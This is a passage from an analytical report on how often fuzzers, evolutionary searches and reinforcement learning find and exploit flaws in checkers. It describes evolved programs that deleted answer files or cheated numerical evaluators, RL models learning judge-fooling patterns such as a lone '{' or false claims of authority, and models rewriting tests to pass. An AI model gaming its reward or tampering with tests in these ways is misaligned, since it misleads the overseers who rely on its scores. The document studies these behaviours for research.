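Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) derived the same kind of sum without assuming an even spread. The analysis covers what it calls static fuzzing. The program, the fuzzer and the definition of a distinct bug stay the same, no bug appears in more than about 10% of inputs, and the chance of a discovery hardly depends on earlier ones. If bugs fall into groups of similar rarity, the number found after N inputs is

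U(N) = Σ aᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢN))

where aᵢ is the number of bugs in group i and pᵢ is their rate. One group already fitted real fuzzing curves reasonably well, and three groups fitted them almost perfectly. Such a curve eventually levels off, whereas a logarithm keeps rising. Both can fit the same early data and give very different forecasts for a search 1,000 times larger.

More data from the same search may not settle which forecast is right. Microsoft Research considers a program with two groups of bugs, one much rarer than the other. If ten bugs each turn up once in 1,000 inputs on average, and ten others once in 10 million, the fuzzer will probably find all of the common ones within 10,000 inputs. By 100,000 inputs, the curve of bugs found has long been flat, but there is only about a 10% chance that the fuzzer has found even one of the rare bugs. Any extrapolation from this curve will miss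 half of the bugs.

In practice, the number of flaws found can also keep rising for a long time. Microsoft Research cites a 2008 analysis of more than 250 file parsers in Windows Vista, in which 500,000 inputs were enough to find at least one crash in most of the parsers that crashed. The same team ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs, and its curve still had not flattened.

The rates also seem to depend more on the fuzzer than on the program. Microsoft Research reports that a sophisticated fuzzer often stops finding anything after millions of inputs, and then someone finds many new bugs with a five-line script. It concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. This is a judgement from experience, but later tests of logic solvers suggest the same.

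### Fuzzing programs that are checkers

A crash in a checker is a nuisance, but only a wrong acceptance can make a failed attempt count as a success. Testers have looked for wrong acceptances in SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. A program verifier may use a solver to check whether any input leads to an error. If the solver wrongly reports that none does, the verifier certifies a faulty program. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, call this kind of wrong answer a critical bug.

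An ordinary fuzzer would miss such a bug because nothing crashes. The researchers' fuzzer, STORM, can detect it by building formulas that are known to have a solution. It takes an existing formula, assigns values to the variables and works out which parts of the formula are true and which are false. It then combines these parts into new formulas, negating the false ones. The assigned values always satisfy the new formulas, so a solver that reports no solution must be wrong.

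STORM started from nearly 194,000 formulas and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in three of the seven solvers tested: 23 in Z3 (including its string solver and development versions), 4 in Yices2 and 2 in MathSAT5. The original formulas had revealed none of them. When Mansur and colleagues ran STORM on solver versions with 21 already known critical bugs, it found only 6 of them.

Reruns of STORM show how much discovery rates depend on the search. Two of the bugs STORM had found earlier did not reappear in any of eight repeat runs, under any of the settings tried. For the others, letting STORM put more assertions into each formula reduced the median number of formulas needed to find a bug by a factor of up to 11. With the same solver and the same bugs, changing this one setting could therefore have as much effect as an elevenfold change in budget.

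In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used GPT-4 to write generators for formulas, including ones that use newer solver features, and compared the answers of different solvers or solver versions. About ten million formulas produced 727 that triggered a bug and 45 bug reports for the solvers Z3 and cvc5. That is roughly one triggering formula in 14,000 and one reported bug per 220,000 formulas.

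Of the 45 reports, 35 concerned crashes and 6 concerned invalid solutions. Only 4 were soundness bugs, in which two solvers give opposite answers about whether a formula has a solution. That is about one per 2.5 million formulas, and some of the four may not be the kind that lets a verifier accept a faulty program. These figures are averages over the whole campaign, and the solvers were changing during that time, so the figures can't confirm or refute a logarithmic curve.

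In a separate 24-hour comparison on known bugs in recent solver releases, Once4All found the most, and none of six older fuzzers, including STORM, found more than three. Only Once4All reached cvc5's code for reasoning about sets, so the older fuzzers' discovery rate for bugs there was effectively zero, however long they ran. Sun and colleagues observed that code coverage approached saturation after about 20 hours for every fuzzer. However, logarithmic growth would look much the same, because the last 4 of 24 hours add only about a quarter of a doubling in running time.

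Published results on fuzzing proof checkers mostly give the number of bugs found but not the number of inputs tested. *Keel* (2026) describes fuzzing BCF's checker, which checks proofs about small programs loaded into an operating system's kernel. The fuzzer altered valid-looking proof certificates and gave each one to both BCF's checker and Keel, a second checker that has been proved sound. It found five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found. Some of the checker's bugs cause invalid memory reads, and a 180-byte certificate can trigger one. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) also reports several issues in the program verifier VerCors.

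Proofs can make flaws rarer, but only in the parts they cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a compression library that had been verified in Lean. The fuzzer found two bugs in 105 million runs, according to the passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). Both were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime software that Lean programs rely on. The fuzzing targeted a verified program, not Lean's proof checker, so the result doesn't show how often a search would find a false proof.

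### Where a language model differs from a fuzzer

*Most of the flaws that fuzzers usually count would earn no reward in reinforcement learning.* LibFuzzer and AFL report crashes and keep inputs that reach new code. STORM needed formulas with known answers to recognise a wrong acceptance. In reinforcement learning, a wrong acceptance earns the reward even if no one recognises it, while most crashes earn nothing. Of the 45 reports on Z3 and cvc5, for example, only 4 were soundness bugs. With so few relevant flaws, discoveries are likely to come in irregular jumps.

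Sampling from a language model also produces far fewer attempts than fuzzing. The OSS-Fuzz programs in the 2020 study each ran more than 1,000 times a second, or over 20 million inputs in six hours. At that speed, a fuzzer would take less than three minutes to try 174,760 inputs, the number of outputs that Lyu and colleagues drew from a language model. With so few attempts, a model that sampled as blindly as a fuzzer would rarely find more than the checker's most common flaws.

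Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can reason about the checker's code, and doing so changes the rates pᵢ. Recent soundness bugs in Lean's kernel show what this makes possible. Such bugs let the kernel certify a proof of a false statement, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) called them "rare but not entirely non-existent". Two became known within a week in July 2026. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel can exploit that bug.

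The other bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions, outside the kernel, that made a nonsensical proof appear checked. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

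These accounts omit how many attempts the discoveries took, so they give no discovery rate. The goal of the search is also not always clear. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager on whether AI systems will exploit such bugs, points out that OpenAI may have found some of the soundness bugs it reported without looking for them.

Kumar's bug also shows why a second checker can be weaker protection against a reasoning searcher than against a fuzzer. An independent Lean checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to Lean. If blind inputs triggered each bug independently once in a million attempts, they would trigger both together once in a trillion, whereas someone who understands both bugs can write a proof that uses them.

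*Unlike fuzzing, reinforcement learning repeats what worked.* Once a model has discovered an exploit, training can make it much more frequent, though it still counts as one distinct flaw. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, and testers count many inputs that trigger the same bug as one discovery. Coverage-guided fuzzers do learn during a search, and the new-flaw law still fitted their results, so it can hold under some adaptation. But they learn to reach new code, which leads them away from what they have already found.

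The speed-up law also applies to repeated sampling from a fixed model with a fixed checker, because it requires only independent attempts and constant rates. Ten times as many attempts per day will find a given exploit ten times sooner on average. Training on the results violates both conditions, and so does giving one attempt access to another's findings.

The new-flaw law needs new evidence even for a fixed model. Flaw rates depend heavily on the searcher, so fuzzing data can't show how they are distributed for a language model. A developer would have to run the same model against the same set of checkers and count the distinct exploits found as the number of attempts grows by several orders of magnitude.

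## Exploits in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search uses earlier scores to generate new candidates, unlike repeated sampling from a fixed model. It keeps a population of candidates, such as programs or robot designs. In each round, it makes altered copies of some candidates (variation), runs the checker on each copy (scoring), and chooses the parents of the next round, mostly by favoring high scores (selection). After a few rounds, most new candidates are variants of ones that already scored well.

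Evolutionary search makes variants of high-scoring candidates, including those that score well because of a flaw in the checker. It can also develop an exploit gradually, because a candidate that triggers a flaw weakly and scores slightly better as a result can survive and have descendants that trigger it more strongly.

### Reaching a rare flaw in steps

Suppose an exploit needs two changes to a program, A and B, and each appears independently in 1 of every 1,000 new candidates. Both appear together in one candidate in a million, so independent sampling needs a million candidates on average. If A alone raises the score a little, an evolutionary search finds A after about 1,000 candidates, keeps it, and builds its next candidates on programs that contain it. It then finds B after about 1,000 more, for an average total of 2,000 candidates, 500 times fewer than independent sampling needs.

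| Candidates | Chance of the exploit, both changes at once | Chance of the exploit, one change after the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |

With x = n/1,000, the chance in the last column after n candidates is

1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

For small x this is close to x²/2, so doubling a small budget quadruples the chance of an exploit, compared with only doubling it under independent sampling. If an exploit needs m such steps, its chance at first grows with the m-th power of the budget.

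This makes small pilot runs misleading. In the example, a run of 100 candidates finds the exploit 0.5% of the time, and a run of 1,000 finds it 26% of the time. A developer who treated the larger run as ten such pilots would expect a chance of only about 5%.

The example assumes that every later candidate inherits A. In a real population, a legitimate improvement may displace A before B appears. If only one in ten appearances of A lasted long enough for B to appear, the search would need about 11,000 candidates, which is still about 90 times fewer than a million.

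The advantage disappears if one part of an exploit doesn't raise the score by itself. Under a pass-or-fail checker, a partial exploit fails like any other wrong answer, and selection discards it. But people who run evolutionary searches often prefer graded scores, because these also guide the search towards valid solutions. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, to look for sets of cylinders that all touch each other. They report that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching cylinders would have. A smooth score can also lead a search to a flaw in the checker by rewarding partial progress towards it.

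### Bugs in simulators and scoring code

People who evolve robots and programs have traded stories about such flaws for decades. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. Some are about badly stated goals, but in the three below, the fault was in the simulator or the scoring code.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam or jumped. His simulator estimated movement in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. A separate bug in the collision code threw creatures into the air if they knocked two corners of their bodies together in a certain way.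 Sims's typical runs had 300 creatures per generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so each run tested at most about 30,000 candidates. The story doesn't include when either exploit first appeared.

Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft with a cable. The simulator gave better scores to controllers that put less force on the aircraft and its pilot. Some controllers produced a force too large for the memory set aside to store it, so the recorded value wrapped round to zero and they received the best possible score for force.

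In an experiment on automatic program repair, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave every program full marks.

Selection could have helped more in some of these three cases than in others. A creature that twitches slightly faster gains slightly more speed, so a search can reach that exploit through small improvements. In the aircraft simulator, a larger force makes the score worse until the number wraps round, so the search has to jump to the exploit. Deleting the files works completely or not at all, which fits the sudden run of perfect scores. For flaws like these last two, evolution has little advantage over independent sampling before the first discovery.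 Afterwards it can spread the exploit quickly, though this wasn't necessary in the repair experiment, where one candidate had broken the checker for the whole population.

### When a language model writes the variants

In AlphaEvolve, the language model receives some of the better programs found so far and rewrites them. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then runs and scores the result. Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. In their usual setup, the evolved program is a search procedure that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. A single call to the language model can produce a program that tests millions of constructions against the scoring function, so the number of model calls greatly understates the optimization pressure on the checker. If the current best construction exploits a flaw in the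 checker, every later procedure starts from that exploit.

The team's first problem, which they tried before developing this setup, was to find a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible relative to the function's size. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical method to get an impossibly high score. The team suggested fixing this by allowing only bounded functions made of flat steps of equal width, a restriction that had worked on related problems.

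The AlphaEvolve team rewrote the evaluator for a problem about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The problem is to find how few triangles a graph can contain for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart of triangles against edges, and it tried to minimise the area under straight lines joining the points. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can run below it, through combinations that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which gave it a better score than the proven optimum. The team replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds between any two points, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

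In a third case, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions and could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had the answer. The evolved programs found phrasings that made the model include the formula in its reply, which is a leaked answer rather than a checker exploit. The team then restricted the replies to yes or no.

On other problems, Georgiev and colleagues closed loopholes before AlphaEvolve could use them. AlphaEvolve might have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator checked that all contacts lay inside a box 100 units wide. In a problem about points in the plane, the evaluator gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three lay almost on a line. For one family of problems, the team had a fast verifier that used rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used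 exact fractions. The number of exploits in such a project therefore depends partly on how many the researchers foresaw.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind, lists an "unhackable evaluator", designed by hand, among the things a user must prepare before the search begins. The paper's experiments suggest how demanding this is. One task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The evaluator, taken from an earlier open-source system, let circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to a millionth. Shrinking every radius by a millionth makes such a packing strictly valid and lowers the total by 0.000026. The best total beat AlphaEvolve's by 0.00012, so the improvement was real. It beat the total from another system, ShinkaEvolve, by only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of what the tolerance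 can add. A difference that small means little unless both evaluators allow the same overlap.

Wang and colleagues also corrected several typos in an evaluation function that the AlphaEvolve team had provided for another problem. The typos changed the problem being evaluated, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Odd results late in a run can look like exploits when they are not. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Towards the end of one run of about 2,500 candidates, the best programs contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The team thought the comments probably came from one of its own prompts, which had asked for crazy ideas, rather than from a fault in the evaluator.

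The evaluator's scores were also noisy. Training the same probe from different random starting values gives different scores, and selection keeps the lucky ones. If 2,500 equally good candidates had scores with normally distributed noise, the best would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their run came from such luck, and the evolved probes did gain less on test data than in the evaluator's scores. Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise. In another application of AlphaEvolve, the team's scoring code counted a missing response as a success, and the search sometimes optimized for getting no response. The team then changed the code to count missing responses as failures.

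### From anecdotes to counts

Exploits of this kind appear in simulated creatures from the 1990s, program repair, and language models working on geometry. These systems have very little in common, so the exploits are clearly not peculiar to one program or team. It is much harder to say how often they occur.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) is a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One participant found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function, but a candidate program could choose what type of object to pass to that function. An AI critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment, but the paper still describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. It gives no count, although the researchers logged all the experiments.

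Collections of stories don't record the total number of runs, so they can't give a rate of exploit discovery. People contribute the runs that surprised them, not those in which the checker worked, so thirty stories could come from 300 runs or from 300,000.

Exploits can also go unreported or unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers often treat surprises as obstacles, so they fix the bug or refocus the experiment, and others hear of it only by word of mouth. Exploits are also easiest to notice when they produce an impossible score. The exploit in the graph problem was noticed because the problem had a proven optimum, but on an open problem, a flaw that added 1% to the record might be mistaken for progress. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

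Few of the reports vary the search budget. Georgiev and colleagues did so for one problem, using 2 to 20 parallel threads and running 10 to 100 experiments at each setting, but they measured how fast AlphaEvolve beat the existing record, not how often it exploited the evaluator. Comparing published runs of different sizes is a poor substitute because the largest runs often have the best checkers. Teams tend to repair the checker after a small run before starting a large one, which is roughly what Kramár and colleagues recommend.

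*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a rate. The researchers ran three evolutionary systems, all driven by GPT-5 mini, on five tasks. Each system made 40 separate runs of 200 iterations on each task, for a total of 120 runs per task. The researchers then checked whether the best program in each run had actually solved the task.

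| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | A schedule with only 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | A plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to a language model | A server that answered 2% of them | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No invalid result | 0 of 120 |
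| Placing points to avoid small triangles | No invalid result | 0 of 120 |

The share of exploited runs ranged from zero to 18%, even though the model, the three systems and the number of iterations were the same. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks validated the output themselves. These figures apply to particular scorers, so averaging them would not give a general rate for evolutionary search.

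Selection can also fill a run with programs that use the same exploit. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used one exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs. Counting programs instead of runs would therefore count one discovery dozens of times.

It is less clear whether evolution found anything that sampling would have missed. The scheduling exploit scored about five times as high as the best of 8,000 programs that the same model wrote independently, so apparently none of those used it. But evolution found the exploit three times in 24,000 programs, or once per 8,000. At that rate, 8,000 independent programs would miss it 37% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Oved and colleagues found no scheduling exploit in 118 runs with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that is also too few runs to separate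 the model's influence from luck.

They counted exploits only among the best programs of complete runs, so the counts can't show how the risk grows with the number of iterations. The exploit behind the fivefold score appeared early and took little compute to find. If that is typical, a run that doesn't find the exploit early may settle on other designs and never find it, and extra iterations would add much less risk than in the two-step example.

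## When reinforcement learning first picks up an exploit

Reinforcement learning also builds on what scored well, but it adjusts the model's weights instead of keeping a pool of candidates. A single rewarded exploit only slightly raises the chance of another, so early in training the search is close to repeated sampling from a fixed model. Onset, the step at which an exploit becomes a lasting, measurable part of the outputs, comes only after the exploit has been rewarded enough times.

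### One training step

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, one training step goes like this:

1. The model writes 8 answers to each of 32 problems, 256 in total.
2. The checker gives every answer a reward, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.
3. For each problem, the algorithm subtracts the mean of the 8 rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
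4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the checker accepts a share q of the 8 answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If only one of the 8 answers passes, it gets an advantage of 2.47. If 7 pass, each of them gets only 0.35. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The calculation uses only the rewards, so an accepted exploit gets the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group.

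The model can learn an exploit directly only if it produces the exploit during training and the checker accepts it. The expected number of times this happens per step is the exposure:

x = N × propensity × false-positive rate

Here N is the number of outputs per step. If onset takes R rewarded exploits and they arrive at a constant rate of x per step, onset comes near step R/x.

Suppose N is 256, the model attempts an exploit in 2% of its outputs, and the checker accepts 60% of those attempts. Then x is about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. If onset takes 400 rewards, it occurs near step 130. If the model attempts the exploit in only 0.01% of its outputs, the exploit earns a reward about once every 65 steps, and onset moves to about step 26,000. An experiment lasting a few hundred steps would show no sign of it.

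This estimate ignores reinforcement before onset. Each reward raises the propensity a little, so later rewards follow sooner and onset should come earlier than R/x.

### Which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which of a checker's flaws a model will exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One of seven judge models supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct but did not affect training.

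The researchers tracked 14 patterns of answers that fool judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. The original model almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers with each pattern. They made three versions of the model and rotated the doses so that every pattern had every dose once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern was therefore the same in all three versions, while the model's tendency to produce it changed.

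Before training, the researchers measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each version's propensities in 4,000 outputs per difficulty level. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and included three controls with no planted patterns. The researchers tested the model on 200 outputs every 10 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

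Exploits occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the first exploited pattern in these runs and in ten later ones.

| Patterns ranked by | 12 main runs with exploitation | 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 6 runs with two planted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

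In 5 of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate alone was smaller for predicting whether a model would exploit a pattern at all. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited case, exposure ranked the exploited case higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate. Most patterns that a judge never accepts are easy to rule out with either measure.

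A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had trained further for grading. The further-trained judge was 98% accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93% for the original, but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

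### How onset depends on exposure

Onset was almost exactly proportional to one over exposure. On logarithmic axes, the line through the 12 first onsets had a slope of −1.03:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

On the fitted line, an exposure of 1 gives an onset near step 280, and halving the exposure roughly doubles the number of steps before onset. The example above has an exposure of 3.1, so the line puts its onset at about step 89, compared with step 130 from the constant-rate estimate. Before onset, the winning patterns had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by their starting exposure.

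It may seem odd that the one-over-exposure rule survives this growth. In the simplest model of such training, each kind of output has one adjustable weight, which rises only when the model samples that output and the checker rewards it. A more common exploit earns more rewards, and each reward also adds more to its propensity p. Both effects are proportional to p, so growth is proportional to p²:

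dp/dt = cp², which gives t = (1/c)(1/p₀ − 1/p)

If the starting propensity p₀ is small, the time is close to 1/(cp₀), so the rule holds even with reinforcement. The alternative is that the propensity grows by a constant percentage per step, perhaps because rewards on one problem strengthen the exploit on all the others:

dp/dt = kp, which gives t = (1/k) ln(p/p₀)

Rarity matters much less under the second equation. Reaching 5% takes 2.4 times as long from 0.1% as from 1%, compared with about 12 times as long under the first. The data fit the first equation slightly better, but the main runs had only 14 onsets, which is too few to settle the matter. Across those onsets, exposure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with onset time, and a formula based on constant percentage growth had a correlation of 0.73.

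No pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. Exposures below 1.92 aren't necessarily safe, because the runs stopped at 300 steps and a slower pattern may have needed more. Exploiting one pattern also leaves less room for exploiting the others, so a pattern that would have reached onset alone can fail to do so in a run where the model learns to exploit another.

### Predictions recorded before training

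Because an equation fitted to finished runs should agree with those runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In four of these, a rule rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's decision. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. These exploits began at steps 60, 80 and 50; the predictions were 55, 61 and 66. In the fourth run, the predicted exploit, a pattern that imitates a system message, never spread. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted among the model's starting outputs.

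The other six runs had only two planted patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different first exploits. In one run, claims of authority made up 2.1% of the model's outputs and the judge accepted 61% of them, while unsupported claims of correctness made up 0.6% and the judge accepted 90%. The model picked up the claims of authority first, and their exposure was 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the claims of correctness. The pattern with the higher exposure was the first exploit in all six runs.

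These cases were fairly clear-cut, because the researchers trained only versions in which the largest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next largest. The timing test was lenient too, because the predicted windows ran from about half to almost twice the central estimate. All six onsets fell inside their windows, but each came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

Exposure at the start doesn't predict which exploit will dominate later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. The same kind of late onset occurred in two main runs and one run with a blocked pattern. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

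With group normalization, training reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the group's average. At the start, the judge rejects most of the group, so almost any frequently accepted pattern is reinforced. Once a pattern with 60% acceptance fills the group, the average is close to 60%, and only a pattern with higher acceptance can gain on it, provided the model still produces that pattern. In one run, the pattern with higher acceptance had already vanished from the outputs, so the model kept using the one it had picked up first.

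### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Half of the runs with the four main judges used hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and the other half used easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in none did it exploit the judge only on the easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures up to 9.4 did not become more frequent.

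The judges accepted these patterns equally often on both sets, so the difference comes from the size of the advantage each accepted exploit received, rather than the number of rewards. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. At those rates, the advantage formula gives an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

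The penalty for rejected attempts matters as well. If f is the false-positive rate of a pattern, its average advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With f = 60%, this quantity is +0.96 when the judge accepts 21% of all outputs, and −0.08 when it accepts 64%. The same exploit thus becomes more common on hard problems and slowly becomes rarer on easy ones, although the judge rewards it equally often on both. Lyu and colleagues found that multiplying this quantity by propensity predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

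Reinforcement learning can pick up an exploit even when the task is easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts that had to meet up to nine formal requirements. A hidden part of the reward went to any text that contained an irrelevant word, usually "silver". When the model had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained the word by step 38. Reaching that share took about 50 steps when the requirements were so easy that every text met them. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model could still improve gradually at the real task.

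The two results are compatible because the rewards differ. A pass-or-fail judge can't score an exploit above a correct answer, so an exploit can add little reward on easy problems. Prime Intellect used a graded reward, in which the word added a bonus even to a perfect text. Once every text in a group is perfect, their rewards differ only because of the word, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference.

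### Runs in which more steps brought little

In their three control runs, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with no planted patterns against the most vulnerable judge on hard problems, and saw no exploitation in 300 steps. In a separate check with another judge, only 5 of the original model's 76,800 outputs were of the 14 kinds.

Low exposure is enough to explain why the controls didn't pick up an exploit. Only about 1 in 9,200 outputs fitted a pattern. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the model would have received less than 0.03 rewards per step, or about eight in the whole run, and the fitted equation would predict onset after step 10,000. The controls therefore can't show that a much longer run would have stayed free of exploits.

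EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similarly disappointing result on programming tasks, where models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 problems with 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could work out the flaw. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns.

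In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure checker's scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were honest attempts that produced faulty programs but passed weak tests, so the model learned the intended exploits even more slowly than the gap suggests.

Ability alone doesn't explain the result. EleutherAI next fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Qwen could find the flaws but rarely tried to unless asked. This low propensity would plausibly have kept exposure low in training, and a prompt asking for exploits would have raised exposure. However, EleutherAI didn't measure each exploit's exposure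 before the reinforcement learning runs.

An exploit can earn its first reward without the model trying to cheat. In a later project, EleutherAI used fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning and searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had no such words in the reasoning, and most looked accidental. At a later checkpoint, the figure was 17% of 192. A keyword search can miss unwritten intentions. Still, a developer who measures propensity by looking for signs of intent could miss many of the outputs that earn the first rewards.

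### A little hacking in the fine-tuning data

Models often learn from the outputs of a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins, and those outputs can contain exploits that nobody planted. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it submits one file with its solution and another with the test. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or rewriting the test to always pass. A hidden check shows which answers are correct.

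Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat and the other six improved at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Yet several learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%.

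The examples also affected which exploit each model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. For all three models, cheating began latest with the 5% set. The researchers attribute this to the proportion of hacks. But the number of hacks also rose with the proportion, from 100 to 400, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

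Higher exposure is the natural explanation for these results. Rewriting the test makes the checker accept the answer almost every time, so even a small rise in the propensity to do it brings in extra reward. Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation less well, because it was fine-tuned on the same 15,600 solutions but its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout training. Fine-tuning may have raised its propensity less, or its correct answers may have competed better with cheating. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a precise measurement of each model's propensity after fine-tuning.

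### A code loophole that took about 100 steps

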